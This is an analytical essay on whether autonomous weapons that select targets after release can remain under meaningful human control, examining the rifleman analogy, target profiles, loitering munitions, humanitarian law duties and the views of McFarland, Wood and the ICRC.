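# Meaningful human control over weapons after release: does autonomy extend human agency?

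## From the decision to fire to the moment of impact

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of weapons. It requires that a person have real control over the force a weapon applies, not just a part in setting it off. Governments, campaigners, military officers and philosophers have argued about the standard since the phrase appeared in 2013, mostly about how it applies to autonomous weapon systems. Once a person has activated them, these weapons can select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike.

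Part of the difficulty is much older than these weapons. Anyone who throws, shoots or drops something at an enemy does harm some time after deciding to, and usually can't intervene in between. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a paper for a Washington think tank, observe that this has been the norm since the sling and stone. Only guided weapons with communications links, a very recent invention, let people redirect or abort a projectile in flight. The delay is a second or two for a stone but hours for some weapons now in service, and what the user knew at the start may no longer be true when the weapon strikes.

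A munition is the object that does the damage, such as a bullet, shell, missile or armed drone. A weapon system includes the munition as well as the equipment, people and means of delivery. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) takes both definitions from the Pentagon's dictionary. Release is the moment after which the user can no longer change the munition's instructions, unless a link exists for correction or recall.

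How much the gap matters depends on its length, which can vary widely even between weapons that do the same job. The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both destroy enemy radars, and Scharre and Horowitz calculate their flight times from range and speed. HARM reaches at most 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy reaches 500 kilometres at no more than 185 kilometres per hour and can fly for at least 2.7 hours, some 36 times as long. A pilot who fires a HARM must already know of a particular radar, because the missile has no time to search for one. The Harpy is a loitering munition, an armed aircraft that circles until it, or in other models its operator, finds a target. Even if its sensor is no more sophisticated than the missile's, whoever launches it need only expect radars of a certain kind to appear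 somewhere in the area.

The table compares these two with three more familiar munitions. The times for the bullet and the shell are rough values from ordinary ballistics, and a mine has no typical time.

| Munition | Time between release and effect | What can change in that time | Can the user correct or recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | Under half a second at 300 metres | The target ducks, or someone steps into the line of fire | No |
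| Artillery shell (unguided) | Tens of seconds, or more than a minute at long range | Vehicles drive off, people enter the impact area | No |
| Fire-and-forget homing missile | About 4.5 minutes at full range (HARM) | The target moves or switches off its radar, another emitter comes into the seeker's view | No, though some other guided missiles have a link for retargeting |
| Loitering munition | 2.7 hours or more (Harpy) | Civilians and friendly units come and go, the commander's purpose changes | Not the Harpy; some other models keep an operator in contact |
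| Anti-tank mine | No fixed time: possibly days, possibly decades | The front moves, farmers return, the war ends | Not by signal, as a rule; the user can dig it up while holding the ground and a record of where it lies |

The weapons also differ in how much their users know about where the harm will happen. A cruise missile can also fly for several hours, but a person has chosen exactly where it will strike. The mine lasts longest of the weapons in the table and never moves, so its user knows where the harm will happen, though not when or to whom. Governments have still treated an open-ended delay as a problem in itself. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, cites two treaty rules that limit how long mines stay active, one from 1907 for sea mines that drift free and a later one for anti-personnel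 mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The most widely used definition comes from a 2012 Pentagon directive, which counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further human involvement. A weapon that only flies, navigates or avoids obstacles without a pilot is not autonomous in this sense. Work distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether a person chooses the target, or a specific group of targets, before activating the weapon or the selection happens afterwards.

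This is mostly clear, but "a specific group of targets" is open to interpretation. The American CBU-105 bomb releases 40 small submunitions over a column of tanks, and each one finds its own vehicle by laser and infrared sensor. Because a person picked the column, Work counts the bomb as semi-autonomous. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, the British campaign organisation Article 36 discusses a similar weapon, the SMArt 155 artillery shell. It points out that once the commander has fixed the search area, he has no further say over what the shell hits inside it. The shell will strike the first object that matches its target profile. Both descriptions are fair, but they differ over how precisely a person must pick out a target for it to count as that person's choice.

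Such a weapon compares its sensor readings with a target profile, which describes the shape, heat, sound or radar signal that an object must match before the weapon engages it. It does not recognise an enemy as an enemy. Work says that American designs check each object against a library of approved targets and do not attack without a match. This guards against attacks on unfamiliar objects but does much less to protect objects that resemble targets. According to the 2013 memorandum, if the profile is the heat of a fighting vehicle's engine, a tractor, a lorry or a school bus may match it. Even a correct match does not establish that an attack is lawful, because the same object can be a lawful target in one place and a civilian object in another.

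None of this requires machine learning, the technique by which software derives its own rules from examples. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to perform an intended task without human intervention, through the interaction of its sensors and programming with its surroundings. The survey reports that automatic target recognition has existed since the 1970s, while the use of machine learning in weapons was still experimental at the time of writing. The American CAPTOR mine, one of Work's examples, needed little computing. In service from 1979, it sat anchored on the deep sea floor, ignored the noise of surface ships, listened for the sound of a hostile submarine and then released a torpedo at it. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, noted in November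 2026 that not all autonomous weapons rely on artificial intelligence, and that the behaviour of those that do may become harder to predict or explain.

People in this field describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target and firing at it. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon can engage by itself while a person watches and can override it. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of air and missile defence, such as the American Aegis and Patriot systems, where incoming missiles may leave no time for approval. They counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems of this type in use or in development. With a human off the loop, which they call "out of the loop", nobody can approve or override an engagement once the weapon is released. Their example is the Harpy.

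A person counts as "in the loop" if they chose the target, even if no one can change the outcome after firing. For example, a pilot who fires an air-to-air missile at an aircraft beyond the horizon is in the loop, but may never see the target and may have no way to call the missile back. The pilot judges the target from radar data, speed, altitude and identification signals. The missile may not switch on its seeker until it reaches a certain point in space, so the pilot has to time and aim the shot so that only the target will be in view.

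### Three duties

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. Three of its duties recur in the argument. Distinction requires attackers to aim at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or their property. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target and choosing suitable weapons and methods. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if the circumstances or the information change, as *Autonomous control is human control* notes on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

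These duties fall on people. In a background paper for UN talks, Article 36 (2016) derives them from Articles 51, 52 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It stresses that the treaty addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and argues that machines do not apply legal rules but carry out a process whose results a commander has to foresee. Work, who was the Pentagon's second-in-command for three years, does not want a ban, but he agrees that persons must comply with the law of war and that weapons cannot make legal determinations. The legal question is therefore whether the people who launched a missile obeyed the law.

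The gap between decision and effect affects each duty a little differently. Proportionality requires a forecast of civilian harm, and no formula determines when that harm is excessive, so someone has to judge it before release on the facts available. Distinction depends on what an object is at the time of the strike. The duty to cancel presupposes that someone can still learn of a change and act on it, which no one can do once a bullet has been fired. All three duties apply to an "attack", and how much fighting that word covers is disputed.

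### A phrase that left its own meaning open

In March 2013 a British defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". His ministry's doctrine was less categorical. A 2011 note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be "entirely legal" if the system properly assessed the legal principles.

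Article 36's *Killer Robots* (April 2013) compared the promise with the doctrine. It objected that the promise committed the government to almost nothing. Nobody expects to launch a weapon without setting some parameters for its mission, so in a minimal sense every weapon is already under human control. The organisation therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed its minimum requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, why a given object has been suggested as a target, and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

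Diplomats encountered the phrase in November of that year, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among other things, met in Geneva. Article 36's memorandum for that meeting described two extremes. One is a weapon that roams freely and kills without reporting back to anyone. The other is a person who is "in the loop" but presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. The parties agreed to hold expert talks, which took place on 13–16 May 2014, according to UNODA's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

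The phrase "meaningful human control" caught on in the CCW talks. *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, a report from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, called it the primary point of common ground. The chair's report was more cautious. It said many speakers thought the notion "could be useful to address the question of autonomy", in a passage quoted in Article 36's *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014* (2014). UNIDIR adds that some states wanted more study first.

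UNIDIR's paper also gives good reasons for the phrase's appeal. Delegates could discuss human control without an engineer at hand, and without predicting what software would be able to do in ten years. The phrase fitted existing law, which already assigns responsibility to people, and it left room for ethics. A less lofty reason is implicit in the paper. Governments could support the phrase whether they wanted a person behind every strike or thought careful design and testing were control enough.

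The term "meaningful human control" was deliberately vague. Heather Roff, who developed the idea from 2014 with Article 36's director Richard Moyes, credits him with coining the phrase. In *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she recalls that he privately called it a "political concept", designed to get states to discuss a binding prohibition. Article 36 was open about the vagueness. It wrote in a 2016 paper that the word "meaningful" serves mainly to signal that the necessary form of control still needs defining, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question. Undefined standards are not unusual in this branch of law. UNIDIR points out that treaties forbid "unnecessary suffering" without defining it.

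But leaving the phrase open to interpretation also had drawbacks. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, sees benefits in an imprecise standard for new technology but wants a lower limit on how states may interpret it, so that it adds to the duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions without undercutting them. Crootof reports that some people had by then concluded from the lack of opposition that the principle already bound all states as customary law. That conclusion seems too strong, given that the phrase's supporters had not agreed on what it meant. Diplomats have since largely moved to another wording, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which also lacks an agreed meaning.

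There is no agreement even on what a human must control, or when. UNIDIR noticed early that people were dropping the end of Article 36's formula and speaking of control over weapon systems, or over the functions of finding and attacking targets, as if these were the same as control over an attack. Article 36 (2014) itself described current practice more broadly, as control over when, where and how weapons are used and over their effects. Roff thinks people control the rules and processes that govern a weapon's use rather than the physical weapon, since nobody has physical control of any weapon after release, from slings to nuclear missiles. These accounts place human control at different points between the order and the impact, so a weapon can meet the standard set by one and fail another.

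## What the comparison with a rifleman and a bullet shows

Defenders of autonomous weapons often start from a weapon that nobody finds puzzling. A rifleman can't steer a bullet or call it back, yet no one says he has lost control of his rifle. If his control can end when the bullet leaves the barrel, they argue, then control over a munition that finds its own target can end at release too. Set out in full, the reasoning has six steps:

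1. Once a bullet has left the barrel, the rifleman can't steer, correct or recall it.
2. A rifleman who aims and fires competently still has meaningful control over his weapon.
3. So a person can have meaningful control over a weapon without being able to affect the munition after release.
4. A munition that senses its surroundings after release, and adjusts or aborts within limits its user has set, serves the user's purpose better than a bullet, which can do neither.
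5. A person who can do no less after release than a rifleman can, and whose munition serves his purpose better, has at least as much control as the rifleman.
6. So the user of an autonomous munition can have meaningful control over it, and perhaps more control than a rifleman has.

Steps 1 to 3 are a parity argument, which holds that neither the rifleman nor the user of an autonomous munition can do anything after release, so that inability can't by itself be a fault. Steps 4 to 6 are a surplus argument, which holds that the autonomous munition has something the bullet lacks. Writers tend to treat the two as one argument, although they need different evidence and one can fail while the other holds.

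The parity argument uses the rifle as a counterexample to the rule that a weapon is out of human control whenever nobody can affect it after release. Nobody can affect a bullet after it is fired, yet everyone accepts that a rifle can be under human control. This refutes the rule regardless of what anyone discovers about autonomous weapons. But critics may have other reasons for saying that a particular weapon is out of control, and the rifle example doesn't address those. To conclude that an autonomous munition is as unobjectionable as a bullet, a defender must add the premise that whatever makes the rifleman's position unobjectionable is also true of the munition's user. Any difference between the two cases that explains why people don't object to bullets therefore counts against parity.

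The surplus argument depends on what the munition can do after release. It might abort its attack, home on a target that a person has chosen, or select a target itself. Aborting is the easiest to defend. If two munitions head for the same spot and only one can abort, that one won't hit anything the other would have spared, unless it comes down and explodes somewhere else. Homing mostly reduces misses. Selecting, however, lets a munition hit things that an unguided one would never have reached, and whether that serves the user's purpose depends on how well the munition selects targets.

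Published versions of the comparison usually replace the rifle with another weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, hold that a pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond the horizon has meaningful human control, even though machines supply all his information and then guide the missile. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, makes the parity argument more bluntly in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. If control had to continue after release, he writes, there would be something inherently wrong with planting anti-tank mines, launching fire-and-forget missiles or even firing long-range artillery, "which clearly is not the case".

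Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive on autonomous weapons, gave the example of a radar-homing missile in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The pilot launches it because he believes there is an enemy radar ahead, and after that there is no human supervision or control "of any kind". Horowitz said that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital, and that launching missiles this way has been normal practice since the 1980s. He also said that such weapons are more accurate than the area bombing of the Second World War and generally make civilian casualties less likely.

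That history only partly supports the surplus argument. Guided weapons improved on the bombers of the 1940s because they hit targets that a person had chosen. This is good evidence for homing, but it has little bearing on weapons that choose their own targets, and Horowitz himself classes the radar-homing missile as semi-autonomous.

### Controlling a weapon and controlling the outcome

Wood supports step 2 with cases in which things go wrong but the user still has control. In the simplest, a combatant does his best to spare civilians, but the circumstances change while his bullet is in the air. Wood concludes that nobody has full control over outcomes. People control at most their own actions and the processes they start, and a soldier who chooses a risky tool still controls the tool. He thinks denying this would be absurd, since nearly everything people do risks results they neither want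 nor can prevent.

Wood's most developed case involves a grenade. Enemy fighters are shooting from a building, and a soldier outside can't reliably fire back. A grenade is his best option and perhaps his only one, and stopping the fighters matters enough to justify some risk to anyone else inside. He throws it intending to hit only the enemy, though he knows civilians may be in there too. If the blast kills them, Wood says, the soldier has had bad luck with a weapon he controlled.

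The grenade supports the defenders' case better than the bullet does, because the soldier hasn't singled out any of the people he will hit. But he has chosen the room and the moment, and whatever he knows about the building is only a few seconds old when the grenade explodes.

Wood describes a man who fires blindly into the air. The man has no control over where each bullet lands, but Wood thinks he "very clearly" has meaningful human control over his weapon, and is using it in a grossly negligent and criminal way. Wood argues that if the man lacked such control, then meaningful human control would require "sunny skies and fair weather", because a marksman would also lack it whenever wind moved his bullets off course.

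That doesn't follow, because someone can consistently say that wind leaves control intact and blind fire destroys it, if the test is whether the shooter could foresee roughly where the bullet would go. A moderate crosswind pushes a rifle bullet about 20 centimetres sideways over 300 metres. A marksman can estimate the drift and aim to one side, or hold his fire if the gusts are too strong. The man firing into the air has no estimate of where his bullet will land. Wood requires something similar elsewhere in the same article. He writes that a system is under meaningful human control if its users know it well enough to reasonably foresee the outcomes and to narrow them, and that merely deploying it isn't enough. A man who fires blindly meets that condition only in the sense that he knows how to aim and has chosen not to.

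The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) uses the same image but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that using a weapon whose output nobody can understand, predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing" and amounts to a lack of control over the weapon's effects. The ICRC would therefore ban such weapons. Like Wood, however, it denies that a machine decides anything, and insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and to carry out the attack. Both would condemn the man firing into the air, but they differ over what he has failed to control, which for Wood is the weapon and for the ICRC is its effects.

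The choice between them matters for the standard, though. If blind fire counts as meaningful human control, the phrase excludes almost nothing, which was Article 36's complaint about the British government's promise in 2013. Wood's distinction rightly protects users from blame for bad luck, but it can't establish that they foresaw enough before release. Foreseeing enough is much easier with a bullet than with an autonomous weapon.

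### Predictability

At the UN talks in Geneva in November 2026, the ICRC stressed that autonomous weapons can be "unpredictable". The Associated Press, in a report published by the Los Angeles Times as *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), contrasted these weapons, in its own words, with a bullet that has "a distinct and predictable trajectory".

The word covers two quite different situations. A Harpy dives at any radar of the right kind that it detects. Its user knows this rule, but not whether or where such a radar will transmit. A rifleman is in a similar position on a smaller scale, since he knows the line his bullet will take but not who might step into it. Both know how their weapon will behave, and what they don't know is about the surroundings.

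With some weapons the user may not know the rule either. In its published answers on military AI, the ICRC uses "unpredictable" only for systems whose functioning and effects a human user cannot understand, predict and explain. Its position paper gives two examples. Software that keeps learning may change how a weapon works after an attack has begun, so that it applies force in circumstances its user didn't foresee. In a complex swarm, many machines acting together may produce new behaviour, which a commander can predict only in terms of probabilities.

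The rifleman faces nothing like this. Nobody minds that he can't recall a bullet, partly because he knew when he fired it what it would do. If a weapon's rule is opaque or changing, its unpredictability defeats parity. It also defeats surplus, because no one can vouch that the weapon's adjustments will serve the user's purpose. Wood doesn't defend weapons that learn in the field. He assumes throughout that humans have ultimate control over the program, and thinks some systems probably ought never to be used.

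Defenders have a good reply for weapons with a known rule. Wood points out that no one can predict exactly how fragments from a grenade or bomb will scatter, and that this doesn't cast doubt on the soldier's control over where, when and how carefully he uses the weapon. Unguided shells scatter too. Wood thinks unpredictability may make an attack unlawful, because the user can't confine the harm to military targets, but that this would be a failure of distinction more than a lack of control.

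Scatter is a particular kind of unpredictability, however. Gunners don't know where the next shell will land, but they know from test firings how widely shells spread around the point of aim, and that hits become rarer with distance. Suppose that the target is a tank and that a farmer is driving a tractor two kilometres away. If the spread is a few hundred metres, the farmer is almost perfectly safe. Now suppose that a munition searches the whole area for heavy vehicles. The risk to the tractor is roughly the chance that the search passes over it, multiplied by the chance that the sensors then mistake it for a tank:

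P(tractor struck) ≈ P(found) × P(match, if found)

This formula doesn't include the distance between the tractor and the tank. A stray shell also lands on whatever happens to be there, often an empty field, whereas a false match sends the munition straight at the tractor.

So the user of a searching munition needs different knowledge from a gunner. He must know what else in the area resembles the target, and he can't look that up in a firing table. If he knows it, he can foresee the results of his decision about as well as many gunners can. An uncertain path therefore doesn't rule out either parity or surplus, provided that the user knows the rule and the area.

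### A particular target or anything that fits

A rifleman normally aims at someone he can see, while the user of an autonomous weapon supplies only a description, the target profile. Philosophers call an intention about one particular thing ("that tank") *de re* and an intention about whatever fits a description ("any enemy tank in the valley") *de dicto*.

Maurer, then president of the ICRC, said in a 2021 speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, that autonomous weapons "fire themselves" when something in their environment triggers them, so the user doesn't choose the specific target. He treated this as their defining feature. The ICRC's position paper adds that users probably won't know which person or object will trigger the strike, precisely when and where it will happen, or who else it will affect. It argues that this creates legal compliance problems that don't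 exist, or not to the same degree, when a user picks a specific target at a specific time and place.

But soldiers often act on general intentions. The man with the grenade meant to hit whichever fighters were in the room. Wood imagines a combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map and sends a weapon that can do it. Wood seems right that the combatant wanted to strike every armoured vehicle the weapon hits, although he never saw any of them. The lack of a particular target doesn't defeat parity, because armies have long used grenades and artillery without one, and few people think those weapons are out of control for that reason.

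The comparison seriously weakens the surplus argument. According to step 4, a munition that can sense and adjust serves its user's purpose better than a bullet does. But the munition follows its target profile, not the user's purpose. Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so he would keep it away from building sites. If a tank has driven off before an unguided round arrives, the round will most likely hit the ground. A munition that keeps searching may find a bulldozer and attack it, a mistake that only its ability to adjust makes possible. Maurer gives the example of a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports because they have a similar shape.

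A correct match can also defeat the user's purpose. In Horowitz's example of a radar on a school roof, the radar is real and the missile works as its designers intended. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, described a similar danger in AFP's *Robots tueurs* (2026), where a loitering munition could dive on an enemy radar that stands on infrastructure civilians also use. A soldier who saw the building might hold his fire, but a weapon that senses only radar signals cannot detect what is under the antenna.

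The surplus argument holds for munitions that can only abort or home on a chosen target. The ICRC has little objection to homing, since its definition of autonomous weapons excludes systems that only lock on to targets someone has already defined. For munitions that select their own targets, the argument holds only where the objects that fit the target profile are the same ones the user means to attack. That may well be true of missiles approaching a warship in the open sea, but showing it in a town would take a great deal of evidence.

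### Half a second or several hours

A rifle bullet usually lands before anyone could respond to a change. A person needs about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple signal, and longer to recognise that a situation has changed and decide what to do. Even if a bullet could be recalled, a rifleman could hardly ever do it in time. The rifleman therefore loses almost nothing by being unable to intervene, and very little can change while the bullet is in flight.

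A loitering munition such as the Harpy can fly for hours, long enough for the facts about a target to change. Gisel points out that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates an autonomous weapon but before it fires, and that the law then protects him. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to purely civilian use before the strike. Over several hours, a person with a communications link might learn of such a change and could act on it. Releasing a weapon for a long flight without further control is therefore not equivalent to firing a bullet, because it gives up a chance to respond that a bullet's flight is too short to allow.

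Defenders can instead look for their counterexample among slower weapons, as Wood does, but shells and fire-and-forget missiles add only minutes of delay. Of his examples, only the anti-tank mine waits longer than a loitering munition, and mines are an awkward precedent. Gisel calls anti-personnel mines an old form of autonomous weapon and says they were banned precisely because they are indiscriminate, since whoever lays one can't know whether a soldier or a civilian will step on it. Anti-tank mines are less controversial, but the ICRC says in its position paper that armed forces have used mines in general with unacceptable humanitarian consequences. Wood's "clearly" is too strong here, though he accepts that precautions will probably have to become more extensive as the distance in space and time between release and impact grows.

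A long delay matters much less if the target can't change. A cruise missile may fly for hours towards a fixed fortification without anyone having a reason to reconsider. The ICRC reasons similarly when it asks governments to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. These are much less likely than a bus to become civilian objects before the weapon strikes. The user's information about such targets can stay accurate for hours after release, although a warship's crew can still surrender and a tank can still drive into a village.

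Delay strengthens the surplus argument somewhat, because there is more for a sensor to detect. A munition that breaks off when the radar goes silent, or shuts itself down after an hour as Wood suggests, is better than one that does neither. But it can respond only to changes that its sensors register, and they will miss many of the changes that matter most. The bus looks the same whether it carries soldiers or schoolchildren. Designers also have no agreed gesture of surrender to write into a profile. The ICRC notes that some people read a white flag as surrender and others as a request to negotiate.

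### One shot or many strikes

A bullet has one effect, or occasionally two or three if it passes through its target. The rifleman can't control a bullet in flight, but after each shot he can look at what he has hit and decide whether to fire again. This is a large part of what people mean when they say that he controls his rifle. Comparing a whole autonomous weapon to a single bullet obscures this control. A machine that makes twenty strikes on one activation does what the rifle does and also some of what the rifleman does between shots.

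Horowitz and Scharre stress how old the problem of control is, but they accept that autonomous weapons "arguably add a new dimension". Any weapon can fail, but one failure could lead an autonomous system to engage a large number of wrong targets.

A simple calculation shows why this differs from ordinary error. Suppose each of twenty strikes has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the wrong object. If the errors are independent, as they might be for twenty separate shots by a tired marksman, there will be one wrong strike on average. The chance of at least one is about 64 per cent, and the chance that all twenty go wrong is practically zero. Suppose instead that the errors have a common cause, such as a target profile that happens to match the local buses, and that each mission has a 5 per cent chance of meeting this problem. The average is still one wrong strike per mission, but on average nineteen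 missions out of twenty will have no wrong strikes, and in the other all twenty will be wrong. A user could run several successful missions without any warning of the problem. Someone who could see that the first strike had hit a bus and stop the weapon would prevent the other nineteen strikes.

The parity argument therefore fails when one activation can lead to many strikes, because the operator has no equivalent of the rifleman's control between shots. The surplus argument is also weaker, because it relies on the weapon's ability to find targets, which can repeat the same mistake across strikes. The ICRC holds that a commander must judge before activation whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the entire area and for as long as the weapon is active. It thinks this is possible only under strict limits on the weapon, its targets and its surroundings.

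Armies accept some weapons that have many effects at once. One order can fire a salvo of shells, and no one can learn from the first explosion in time to stop the rest. The objection does not apply to a single-warhead munition launched alone, because it strikes once, like the bullet. Several such munitions striking together are comparable to a salvo, at least with respect to parity.

A Ukrainian case resembles a salvo in this way. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut in 2024 and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI identified the targets. He said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". If his account is right, no one had picked out the men who died, but the users could foresee the outcome quite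 well because they were prepared to destroy everything in the field. For that purpose, the drones' ability to select targets gave them little that a barrage of shells would not have.

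## The view that autonomy carries a human decision forward in time

The comparison with the bullet shows at most that a weapon can be under human control after release. It doesn't explain where that control comes from if nobody is steering. One answer is that it comes from a decision someone made earlier. People who hold this view think an autonomous weapon stores that decision and applies it later, perhaps somewhere the person who made it will never see, rather than replacing it with a machine's decision.

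Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, made this case in a 2018 post on the blog of the ICRC, which publishes outside authors without adopting their views. He explains that a computer in the weapon processes sensor readings, and sometimes messages from operators, and sends instructions to the hardware. People wrote the software, so it contains a decision process that people defined, even if a soldier in the same place would have reasoned differently. Unless something malfunctions, that process determines whether the weapon attacks and how it responds to changes around it. McFarland concludes that control by such software is human control, whether or not anyone can watch or intervene.

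A commander who chooses an autonomous weapon is therefore choosing one kind of human decision over another. He relies on a process that someone defined beforehand instead of a decision that someone makes "live" during the attack. A gunner on a warship who fires at an incoming missile decides live, whereas a crew that sets a defensive gun to fire at anything approaching above a certain speed decides earlier, and probably with more time to think.

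McFarland accepts that the earlier decision may be of a different kind. Depending on how much scope the weapon has, its operator may still select each target, or may make only a broad decision, closer to a policy, that software applies. He does not think commanders may rely on software in all circumstances. Their legal duties stay the same, and some attacks may require a great deal of direct human involvement. He understands meaningful human control as taking whatever human or technical measures will keep an operation lawful and true to the commander's intent.

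He also distinguishes control from other reasons for wanting people involved. Some critics argue that killing by machine violates the dignity of the dead, or that governments will go to war more readily if their own soldiers stay at home. If those arguments succeed, he would make human involvement a separate requirement rather than call it control. The distinction is useful because a weapon could do exactly what its user intended and still be objectionable for either reason.

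### Whose decision the software carries out

McFarland's argument shows that the decision process came from people, but not that the person using the weapon controls it. The programmers may have written the software years earlier, knowing nothing about the valley where someone would launch the weapon, and the user, who does know the valley, has probably never seen the code.

If enemy soldiers captured an autonomous weapon and launched it at its former owners, its designers would have no control over the attack, even though humans wrote the software. If human authorship were enough for human control, every such weapon would be under human control no matter who launched it, even someone who did so by accident. Like the British promise of 2013, this standard would exclude almost nothing.

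One reader of the post asked whether a programmer's choice of software architecture amounts to judging that a particular object is a military objective. It can't, because that judgement depends on facts that don't exist yet when the programmer writes the software. The programmer can decide that objects with a certain radar return count as a match, but someone else has to decide that a matching object is a lawful target in a particular area at a particular time.

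Machine learning also weakens the designer's authorship. An engineer who wrote a rule by hand can point to the line of code that contains it. If the software derived the rule from examples, people wrote the learning procedure and chose the examples, but nobody wrote the rule. McFarland told another reader that developers would have to restrict what a weapon could learn and verify the result as they would any other program. He left open whether lawyers would need to review each significant new behaviour or only the learning process.

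His position survives the objection because it makes meaningful control depend on more than who wrote the software. In a further reply, he writes that it depends on the combined effect of live inputs, software instructions and any other means of control. Human-written software is only one contribution, and the argument still needs an account of what the user adds.

### How a user narrows the possible outcomes

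Wood supplies that account. Like McFarland, he starts by denying that machines decide anything. They receive inputs and execute deterministic or probabilistic processes, and he calls the results "action-outputs" to avoid suggesting that a machine acts. But even if machines decide nothing, an attack isn't necessarily a person's act, since some deaths follow from nobody's decision, as when a rockfall kills a climber. Wood therefore has to show how a result can still be the user's act when the user didn't individually choose it.

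Wood argues that the user shapes the set of things the weapon might do. In the abstract, an autonomous weapon could bring about many outcomes. Its hardware rules out some of them. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. The user rules out more by limiting where and when the weapon operates, and by setting the target profile and the conditions under which a match counts. A competent user can foresee the remaining outcomes and decide whether to accept them. Wood calls a weapon used this way a will-extending system, as opposed to a will-offloading one, to which a person hands over the decision.

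On this account, control comes in degrees. The fewer outcomes remain possible, the more precisely the weapon carries out its user's decision. Some constraints are also more reliable than others. A limited fuel supply still limits the weapon if the software fails, but a boundary that exists only in the software does not.

Wood borrows the terms "policy loop" and "firing loop" from Sean Welsh's 2016 writing on robots in war. In the policy loop, people define the rules that the weapon will mechanically follow. The firing loop is the execution of those rules when the weapon fires. No one is in the Harpy's firing loop, but people are in its policy loop because they chose which radars it should attack and sent it to a particular area. Wood thinks meaningful human control depends on the policy loop.

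The distinction helps clarify what it means for a human to be "in the loop". *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military ethics and AI, warns that "loop" can refer to anything from high-level strategy to tasks performed in real time, so a claim that a human is in the loop means little until someone specifies which loop. But Welsh's terms don't settle who has to be in the policy loop. If the manufacturer fixed the profile and a senior officer chose the area, the soldier who launches the weapon may have contributed only the launch. For Wood's account to apply to him, he must at least understand the rules that others set and be free not to launch.

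### Tanks and bulldozers

Wood's anti-tank weapon, which has radar, sound and vibration sensors, illustrates the narrowing. Wood notes that two real munitions, the Brimstone missile and an American submunition called BAT, work this way between them. Wood's weapon confuses tanks with bulldozers and heavy farm machinery. The table lists Wood's constraints and adds the problems each leaves unsolved.

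| Constraint | Outcomes it removes | Outcomes it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors respond only to large, loud, heavy objects | Attacks on cars and people on foot | Attacks on tanks, bulldozers and large tractors |
| The search area excludes building sites and farmland | Attacks on machines at work there | Attacks on machines that travel through the area |
| The user launches at night | Attacks on farmers who work by day | Attacks on farmers who harvest after dark |
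| All the sensors must report a match | Attacks on objects that match on one sensor by chance | Attacks on bulldozers, which match on all of them |
| A camera must also confirm the match, and certain markings forbid an attack | Attacks on bulldozers and on vehicles with a protective emblem, if the camera sees them clearly | Attacks on vehicles that smoke, fog or mud disguises |
| The weapon shuts down after an hour | Attacks later than that | Mistakes within the hour |

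Adding sensors helps less than one might expect if they all measure much the same thing. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three original sensors wrongly accepts a car 10 per cent of the time and a bulldozer 90 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. If all three must agree, the weapon accepts only one car in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But it still accepts 73 per cent of bulldozers:

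0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

A bulldozer is large, loud and heavy, so the sensors are working correctly when they report a match. Adding a camera that misidentifies only 5 per cent of bulldozers as tanks would reduce the figure to under 4 per cent, because the camera measures something that differs between the two.

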